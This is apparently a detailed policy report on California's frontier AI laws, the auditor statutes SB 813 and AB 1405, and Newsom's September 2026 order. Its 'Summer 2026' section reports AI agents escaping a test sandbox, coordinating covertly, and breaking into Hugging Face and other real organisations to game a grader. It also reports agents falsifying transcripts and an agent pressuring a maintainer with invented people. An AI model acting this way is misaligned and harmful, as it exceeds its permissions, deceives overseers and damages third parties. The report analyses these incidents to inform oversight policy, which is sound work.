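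Legislators dropped the kill switch in two steps. SB 1047 had required a shutdown capability, but the July 2025 version of SB 53 asked developers only to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, which a company could have done in a sentence or two. The 2 September analysis still mentions the disclosure, but the final text does not, so it was probably removed on 5 September. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) for that day's version lists 13 changes, and the closest to this removal is "simplifying disclosure requirements".

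The law still requires a developer to describe in its safety framework how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The developer might describe its shutdown practices there or omit them. If it promises to shut down a model under certain conditions, it must keep that promise until it revises the framework, so a developer that says nothing about shutdown faces less risk of enforcement by the attorney general than one that makes a careful commitment.

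The narrower bill passed by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Anthropic had only narrowly favoured SB 1047 but supported this bill warmly, welcoming disclosure rules in place of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

Newsom was less enthusiastic, at least in one remark. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The advocacy group itself objected that the Act provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state must depend on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing for tougher federal rules, but the text of the Act supports it on this point. California had adopted most of the "trust" half of the experts'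 formula but little of the verification.

### The first year in practice

Some early assessments of the Act were more favorable. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Both then worked on Carnegie's study of how to implement the Act, published on 10 November 2026, eight days before the state's own November report.

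*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still defends the approach, calling the Act "a critical first step" and noting that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But it also finds that risks that were hypothetical when the Act passed have since become real. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, and the paper predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious.

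They conclude that California needs stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input. The first two closely match what lawmakers cut in 2025, when they dropped the audits and made several kinds of incident reportable only if they had caused harm.

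The study's stated aim is to guide the people carrying out the Act, and its summary gives no figures on companies' compliance. It treats some basic questions as open, including which companies such rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. More than a year after Newsom signed the Act, a developer could still reasonably wonder how much detail the state expected.

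Several of the study's contributors have ties to the companies and agencies involved. Cuéllar, a co-author who also co-led the working group that proposed "trust but verify", worked on the study while at Carnegie and has since moved to Anthropic, which the Act regulates. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, a co-author, has joined Cal OES, which receives the incident reports. Phillips-Robins and Stephen Clare now work at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work. Conrad Stosz, another co-author, works at Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models and could gain from a larger market for outside evaluation.

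The study discloses all these affiliations, and none of them shows that anyone slanted a conclusion. But people who helped design an approach tend to judge it favorably, so their praise for the Act deserves less weight than their admission that the state may not be hearing enough about serious incidents.

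## Summer 2026: rogue AI incidents and calls for a slowdown

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, which had escaped from a test, were responsible. By the time Newsom signed his order on 18 September, Anthropic and a British government institute had also disclosed incidents, and a researcher had left Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone.

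### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so it had switched off the usual ones. Each agent was supposed to work alone, inside a virtual computer sealed off from the internet. Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

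Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because its makers did not realise that certain flaws can't be exploited. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. They found they could leave each other notes in a shared system for installing software, and they used weaknesses in the same system to reach the internet.

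The best count of the agents comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and some assigned work to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the board when the attack began.

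The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used other people's accounts on several outside services. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and had administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI said that none of this affected its customers' data.

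### What the agents were after

OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded that they had done so mainly to find out how the test was marked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the marking system would also check how an agent got its flag. They were looking for material on Hugging Face that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed without the break-in.

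In its August account, OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a main cause, though it agrees that many agents kept going because of the imagined check. The difference in emphasis matters for California because a company can guard answers better against agents that merely steal them, but agents that study the examiner are a problem for any law that relies on examiners. That includes Newsom's idea that an independent verification organization should keep checking that a kill switch works. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated marker, and METR saw no sign that they meant to deceive people, but an auditor may have to rely on the same records.

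Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI systems, which often made mistakes, for much of the reading. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to a model for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the text notes it. The agreed scope excluded the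 later intrusion into OpenAI's own network and whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigators also admitted that, while drafting and editing, they were aware that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that, which is a strong argument for putting auditors inside the companies by law.

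### Why nobody stopped the agents sooner

OpenAI controlled the test runs the agents belonged to, so it could have stopped them, but it failed to see that it needed to. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the shared software system. Security staff rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the message board. The leaders handling the problem had not understood what the board was for, and testing resumed on 7 July.

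Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after its own alarm went off six days later.

A law that only required developers to be able to shut down their models would have changed little here. OpenAI did not detect problems in time and, on 27 June, misjudged what it had detected. SB 1047 might have helped OpenAI judge better, because it would have made developers write down in advance when they would shut a model down.

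OpenAI came under pressure to explain itself. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for details of the hack and $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a press event, saying the company was still investigating.

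When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, it called the incident a "warning shot". It had locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now required automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its stronger models during training and tests. For the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI eventually aims to build a kind of kill switch, a system that shuts down seriously misbehaving agents without waiting for a person.

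OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this attack, and the next attack may look different.

### The incidents involving Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described how its Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but somebody had left a connection open by mistake, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment.

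In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took passwords, reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, and kept going after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour, and used passwords from one of them to get further into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

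Anthropic at first judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a fault in the models' values and judgment. By early September it had changed its mind. In a follow-up assessment, it added a fourth incident, from January, and concluded that its models had behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that excused what they were doing.

The change rested partly on an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. When they repeated the experiment with the research model that had originally stopped, it usually continued, so its good behaviour in the July account may have been luck. This reassessment is more credible than the July one because it involved more work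 and made Anthropic look worse.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a third set of incidents on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* described 122 runs of a hacking test in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

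### Were these only test failures?

Some experts thought OpenAI was promoting itself. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity specialist, told Straight Arrow for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's July announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Announcing an unprecedented hack does advertise the power of an AI company's product, but the criticism doesn't fit the August report well, because OpenAI admitted in it to missed warnings and a stalled training programme.

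Other doubts concern what the incidents prove. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that both companies' models had stuck to their assigned tests and not pursued goals of their own. The companies had told them to hack and switched off safeguards, and some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers. The known damage was also modest. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct by AI models "genie behavior", a term that fits agents that fulfill a request by means nobody wanted.

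Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replied that few people seemed ready to accept the implications of the Hugging Face attack. Its author, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called the attack the first publicly known case of autonomous agents designing and carrying out an attack of this kind.

The sceptics are largely right about the causes, but their explanation is not very reassuring. Hundreds of these agents broke into a company even though only a test score was at stake. Impossible tasks don't explain all of this conduct, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had what it needed to complete the task. AISI said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the attempts from succeeding.

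These incidents happened during tests, but that only slightly weakens the case for regulation. Companies test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards off, so a law that covered only released products would miss incidents like these. The limited damage matters more to the choice of remedy. The incidents are a reason to improve monitoring and reporting right away, but a weaker reason to let officials order a shutdown.

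### Reported attempts to make bioweapons

Newsom's order also cites people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons. He may have been referring partly to a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the newspaper found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, and had received detailed, workable answers. Asking these questions doesn't mean that a user tried to build a weapon, and some users were probably just curious.

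Anthropic published more specific cases on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Fox Business reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* that five of the case studies concerned "dual-use" biology, meaning research that can serve medicine or weapons. McPhillips wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the examples included possible gain-of-function research, which can make a germ more contagious or dangerous. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in each case Anthropic suspected the researchers of having ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, hiding who and where they were, or both.

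Anthropic responded by banning accounts. A kill switch would be a strange remedy for this kind of misuse because it would cut off every user to stop a few.

### The September alarm

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI developers sincerely believe their technology could kill everyone by about 2030. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that his main worry was recursive self-improvement. According to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026), he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought competition made trade-offs hard to avoid.

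Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with the warning from Coxon, the departing employee. He personally estimated the danger at more than 10% within the next decade, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. His estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's, and nobody can calculate such a figure from data.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That failed prediction is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to doubt an estimate of 10%. People also had new evidence by September 2026. Researchers told NPR, in a broadcast carried by KLCC (2026), that the Hugging Face attack suggested OpenAI was not ready to control more capable agents, and they doubted that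 Anthropic was either.

By 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in AI development. Kuang reported, without naming them, that several industry leaders endorsed the call that week. President Trump called the demands a "conspiracy".

Two weeks earlier, on 31 August, Anthropic had said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter asking for more coordination on "pacing" AI development. Anthropic said it had put safety ahead of speed itself when it paused some tests and training. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor, so Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry. It presumably included "lawful" because competitors who agree to hold back their products can violate antitrust law. Verification would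 also address the suspicion that a leading company wants its rivals to stop while it continues.

### The events behind the order's wording

The preamble to Newsom's order mentions these events without naming any company. The accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), names only the Hugging Face attack. The links below between the preamble and other incidents are inferences from dates and details.

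| Newsom's words | Most likely events | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons" | Anthropic's five cases, perhaps also the ChatGPT queries | Anthropic published its cases eight days before the order |
| Agents working "at times collectively" | The Hugging Face attack | The press release names it |
| Agents working "at times independently" | The Claude incidents | Each run involved a single agent |
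| "to defeat security protocols that AI companies had put in place" | OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment | Claude used a connection left open by mistake |
| "in some instances undetected for months" | The Claude incidents of January and April | Anthropic found them in August and July |
| "other behavior that raises grave concerns" | Possibly the invented people in the British test | The phrase is too vague to match with confidence |

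The word "individuals" fits the ChatGPT users better than Anthropic's cases, which had suspected government links, so Newsom may have had both in mind. "Undetected for months" is also debatable. OpenAI's agents had been getting around the company's controls since May, but one of its teams noticed within weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The disclosures described separate incidents at different companies, but Newsom combined them in one sentence, which made it easy to imagine agents that broke out of a secure environment and then hacked companies unseen for months.

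Other incidents came to light too late to influence the order. OpenAI disclosed further cases of misbehaving agents in October. One of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the public learned of this only after Newsom had signed. AISI released its first account in August but did not release its fuller analysis of why the models misbehaved until October. The experts advising GovOps could still consider all of this before the November deadline.

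## September 2026: two laws to certify and register AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic, Newsom signed two laws on outside AI auditors, neither of which requires AI companies to hire one. SB 813, written by Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator from Pleasanton, lets the state approve organisations that assess how dangerous an AI system is. AB 1405, written by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member from Orinda, sets up a public registry of auditors who check compliance with state law.

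The Legislature was trying to settle the rules for AI auditors, because the lack of them had hurt earlier bills. Like SB 53, bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care included audits in early versions but lost them, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing. The committee's staff concluded that people wanted audits but nobody had settled who could do them, what standards to use, or how to keep the auditors independent. Four industry groups had made a similar point, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent".

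### What SB 813 does

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organization (IVO) as an AI auditor that GovOps has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing assessment methods. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. The law covers more than frontier models, so an IVO could assess software that screens job applicants as well as a model that might help someone make a weapon.

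The law gave GovOps until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for approval and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It set no date for approving the first IVO. Newsom's order later brought forward the deadlines in both laws.

Applicants must document their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. GovOps must then consider at least four things:

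- whether the applicant can assess AI risks and identify suitable ways to measure them;
- whether it has staff, or can engage people, with enough technical expertise;
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses, which must not manage it or control its conclusions.

An IVO can lose its status for misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping or lapses in cybersecurity. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an IVO may hold a developer's trade secrets or a detailed record of how to get dangerous help from a model.

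The company under assessment may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. But an IVO that earns most of its income from one developer still has a reason not to upset it. The version of 24 August 2026 would have barred any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page of legislative records, shows. Two days later, McNerney's final amendments removed the word "financial". GovOps could partly address this by limiting how much of an IVO's income may come from one client, since it must still consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment. In June, Anthropic had proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them.

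Under SB 813, the state approves AI auditors but does not have to decide how safe a model should be. GovOps must convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

The law also gives IVOs no right of access, so a developer can decide what to show them when it negotiates the contract. Each IVO must report every year to GovOps and the Legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance, but it doesn't have to report what it found in a developer's models. A developer could therefore hire an IVO, get an alarming result and keep the IVO's report private, though a large developer would still have to publish its SB 53 transparency report when it released the model.

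Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. McNerney said it put into law one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert panel, outside assessment. That is partly right, but companies can decline the assessment, which makes it a weak check.

A developer might still want an IVO's assessment to reassure customers or to help in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This clause is what remains of the much stronger protection McNerney first offered companies.

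### The legal shield in the 2025 version

SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapists' patient records. In March, McNerney replaced the whole text with a plan for private AI certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The attorney general would have approved each one for three years at a time. If a certified model or application injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a defence against liability unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

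Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee thought this went much too far. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), they called it "near total immunity" and imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable. The staff added that companies would even have had a reason not to investigate dangers, since knowing about them might help a victim prove intent.

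They also expected certifiers to lower their standards to compete for clients. The attorney general would have had little power to prevent this, because he would have had to approve at least one certifier, could not have changed an applicant's plan and would have relied on certifiers to audit their own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations would qualify and that it was one of them.

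Consumer Attorneys of California, another critic, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, so an injured person should not lose a claim because a certifier's standards were poor. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and two other advocacy groups objected to handing public regulation to private bodies. TechNet, a technology trade group, worried that the certifiers would exclude industry's views and wanted California to rely on established standards bodies.

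A group of academics and other AI experts defended the plan, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for traditional agencies, while independent experts could keep standards up to date. This is a good argument for private verifiers, but it does not justify letting them shield their clients from lawsuits. The committee's staff likewise supported independent evaluation but suggested that the trust a company gained from it might be enough incentive without legal protection.

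McNerney agreed to weaken the shield at the hearing on 29 April 2025. Under the amended bill, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, but the injured person could have rebutted this with evidence. The presumption would not have protected other businesses that used the product. The committee approved the bill 10–0, but it stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee the following month.

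McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. The certifiers had become IVOs, and a new state body, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission, would have approved them, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By June he had expanded the commission's job to include writing two levels of standards. A product would meet the lower level by complying with state law and the higher level by substantially exceeding it. IVOs would be able to judge products against the higher level, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "super-auditors".

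The California Chamber of Commerce replied that seven commissioners could not know enough to oversee standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity. That was a fair criticism of the commission, but less fair of the working groups meant to advise it. Assembly fiscal staff estimated that the plan would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. On 24 August McNerney dropped the commission and both levels of standards and gave the remaining work to GovOps. The change made the bill cheaper and easier to pass, but it left each IVO to propose its own definition of what counts as safe.

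### What AB 1405 does

AB 1405 gave GovOps until 1 January 2029 to open an online registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

Registering is fairly easy and involves no exam. The auditor pays an annual fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, the laws it audits under and its standard operating procedure. GovOps publishes the information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Auditors must still assign people with the skills each audit needs and follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

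The law's independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. An auditor may not take a job if any interest or relationship, other than a reasonable fee, would be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed a company's safety controls cannot later certify them. Former employees of the client must wait 12 months before auditing anything they helped run there.

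The rule on jobs with clients became weaker as the bill moved through the Legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join an AI company can therefore give it a lenient audit and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends. This is a serious gap in a small field where AI companies pay far more than most auditing firms could.

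Each audit report must state what the auditor examined and found, how the client could fix any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its own safety protocols, if the audit covers them. The auditor must also disclose any important gaps in its evidence or access. Otherwise, a company could hide its worst problems from the auditor and then boast of a clean report. The report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to send it to the state or publish it. The auditor must keep the report and supporting evidence for at least ten years.

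Anyone can use the GovOps website to report misconduct by an auditor, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. GovOps can investigate, refer the case to the attorney general, and remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

Licensed accountants must register like other AI auditors, but they satisfy the rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's standards, provided the report covers the required subjects. The California Board of Accountancy handles complaints against them. This avoids giving accountants two sets of ethics rules, but knowing how to check a company's internal controls does not qualify an accountant to test a frontier model.

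### How the two kinds of auditor differ

Suppose a large developer promises in its SB 53 safety framework to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. An auditor under AB 1405 could check whether the company ran the tests and acted on the results as promised. An IVO under SB 813 could test the model and judge whether the company's tests were adequate. A company with a weak framework might pass the compliance audit but fail the safety assessment.

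| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of auditor | Independent verification organization | Registered AI auditor |
| Main question | How risky is this AI system? | Do the company's controls comply with state law? |
| State's role | GovOps approves applicants that meet its criteria | GovOps lists auditors that register and pay a fee |
| Does the law make developers use one? | No | No |
| Original deadline | 1 January 2028, for criteria and procedures | 1 January 2029, for the registry |

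The Governor of California made the same distinction between safety risk and legal compliance when he announced the September order. The statutes are less clear. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts compliance audits, but provides that an IVO does not have to conduct them. An organisation that only tests models for danger can probably become an IVO without joining the AB 1405 registry. GovOps should clarify this, since some of the best evaluators are research groups that may have no interest in compliance work.

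### Votes, supporters and opponents

AB 1405 passed the Assembly by 62 votes to 4 in June 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee shelved it that August and held it for almost a year. Both bills cleared their final votes on 30 August 2026. SB 813 passed by 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, and AB 1405 passed by 60 to 6 in the Assembly and 29 to 10 in the Senate.

Anthropic supported both bills. It wrote that IVOs would "check the homework" of AI developers, and it wanted the state to go further and require independent evaluation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that did not meet high safety standards. Fathom also backed both bills,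 and Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, backed SB 813. Other supporters of AB 1405 included Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy and TechEquity Action.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills. It argued that AI auditing was too immature and that California was choosing audits as the remedy before it had identified the problem. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other technology groups were also still on record against AB 1405 on 25 August, the day of its last amendments. CalMatters records list only the Business Software Alliance against SB 813 at the end of August. Removing the legal shield and the commission from that bill had probably satisfied most of the others, or at least left them with little to oppose.

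The immaturity of AI auditing is a strong argument against requiring every company to buy an audit immediately, but a much weaker one against these laws, which give the state years to prepare and are partly meant to help the profession mature. In 2025, Assembly staff pointed out that AI auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City had begun requiring audits of hiring software. This supports the case for AB 1405 more than for SB 813, because checking a hiring tool for bias is very different from finding out whether an agent can escape from a test environment.

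The alliance made a stronger argument about lawsuits. SB 813 makes audits relevant evidence if they meet a standard "identified" under the law, but does not clearly specify which ones qualify. Companies may feel pressure to buy a supposedly voluntary audit in case a jury later asks why they did not.

Fathom expected competition to create a "race to the top", in which companies would seek verification to win customers, while the judiciary committee's staff feared that certifiers would lower their standards to win clients. Fathom is more likely to be right if customers can tell a strict IVO from a lenient one. The annual reports on methods should help a little with that, but published results would help much more.

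California's approach is also more cautious than two other proposals from 2026. Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require such developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records.

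### The proposed ballot measure

In January, the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to regulate AI companies. The measure would have created a California AI Safety Commission far more powerful than the similarly named commission in McNerney's bill.

Its seven members would have reviewed frontier companies' plans for limiting job losses, safety risks and loss of human control, and could have revoked a company's annual certification. They could also have delayed some increases in AI capabilities and issued emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Fines could have reached 20% of a company's revenue from California, and executives who broke certain rules knowingly and wilfully could have gone to prison for two to six years. Fees, assessments and penalties on the companies would generally have covered the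 cost, which the office estimated at tens of millions of dollars a year.

This would have solved the main problem with SB 813, that companies can ignore it. But California's Legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the measure allows it or voters approve the change, which is a drawback for rules about a technology that changes every few months.

The office's review comes before supporters collect signatures, so it is not evidence that the measure qualified for the ballot. The measure apparently never became law, since in November 2026 state officials were still proposing a power to order emergency shutdowns.

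## 18 September 2026: the order clause by clause

Newsom ordered GovOps to finish the groundwork for IVOs early, open the registry of AI auditors early, and recommend changes to state law. These instructions follow a preamble more than twice as long, in which he wrote that he wanted "a roadmap for further strengthening our nation-leading laws", a fair description of the order.

### Earlier deadlines for the two auditor laws

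The order gives GovOps until 1 May 2027 to write and post the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813's deadline of 1 January 2028. It also moves the deadline for the AB 1405 registry of auditors to 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier than the statute requires.

The May deadline is tight. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and GovOps must also convene the working groups the statute requires. Newsom could shorten the timetable but could not drop the working groups.

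Opening the registry early will have a limited effect because auditors won't have to register during its first 13 months. AB 1405 bars unregistered people from selling or conducting compliance audits only from 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' legislative records, and a governor can't change when a statute starts to bind private firms. The order also provides no money for the faster work, and GovOps can spend the registration fees only after the Legislature appropriates them.

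Both dates fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could extend or withdraw them, which would leave GovOps with only the statutory deadlines.

Still, the IVO deadline matters for the rest of the order, because three of the four changes Newsom asked about depend on IVOs. The state has not approved any, and the order sets no date for approving the first. If lawmakers required companies to use IVOs in early 2027, they would have to delay the requirement's start or let other auditors fill in.

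### What GovOps had to deliver by 16 November

GovOps had 59 days to produce its recommendations, in consultation with Cal OES and "national experts". The working group that Newsom set up after the 2024 veto took almost nine months and produced only general principles.

The recommendations had to address the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changing the law, meaning whether engineers could do what a new law required and whether it would make anyone safer. Newsom did not ask what the changes would cost or whether federal law might override them, though lawmakers would need to know both. But he asked for recommendations on "at least" four subjects, so GovOps could add others. GovOps only had to send the results to his office, and nothing in the order required him to publish them or the Legislature to consider them.

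The four requests also differ in whom they cover. The onsite auditor request applies to "large frontier developers", a term SB 53 defines. The others refer to "frontier AI companies", "frontier models" and "AI companies". A small company that trains a frontier model would therefore be exempt from onsite auditors but might need a kill switch. Newsom may have intended this, but loose drafting is just as likely.

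### Auditors inside the companies

Newsom asked whether the law should require every large frontier developer to "embed designated independent verification organizations onsite in their labs" for periodic audits and evaluations. This would be a big change from SB 813, which expressly does not require any company to engage such an organization, according to GovBuddy's copy of the final text.

"Embed" suggests auditors who work at the company every day, whereas "periodic" suggests auditors who visit. OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what their agents were doing between late May and mid-July. An auditor who worked there might have questioned the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, but one who came every autumn would have read about it later.

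The order also leaves open who would choose the auditor. In SB 813, "designated" means only that GovOps has approved the organisation. If each company chose its own auditor from the approved list and paid for the audit, IVOs would have a reason to be lenient. If the state assigned IVOs, it would have to decide who pays and what to do when a company objects to an auditor that also works for a competitor.

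Newsom also did not specify what the auditors could see or do. They might need records of training runs, the written reasoning of agents in tests, or access to unreleased models. If they found a serious danger, they might have to report it to the state, or only to the company. GovOps had to settle these questions to make the proposal useful, since an on-site auditor with no right to see the records would add very little.

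### Checking the documents companies already produce

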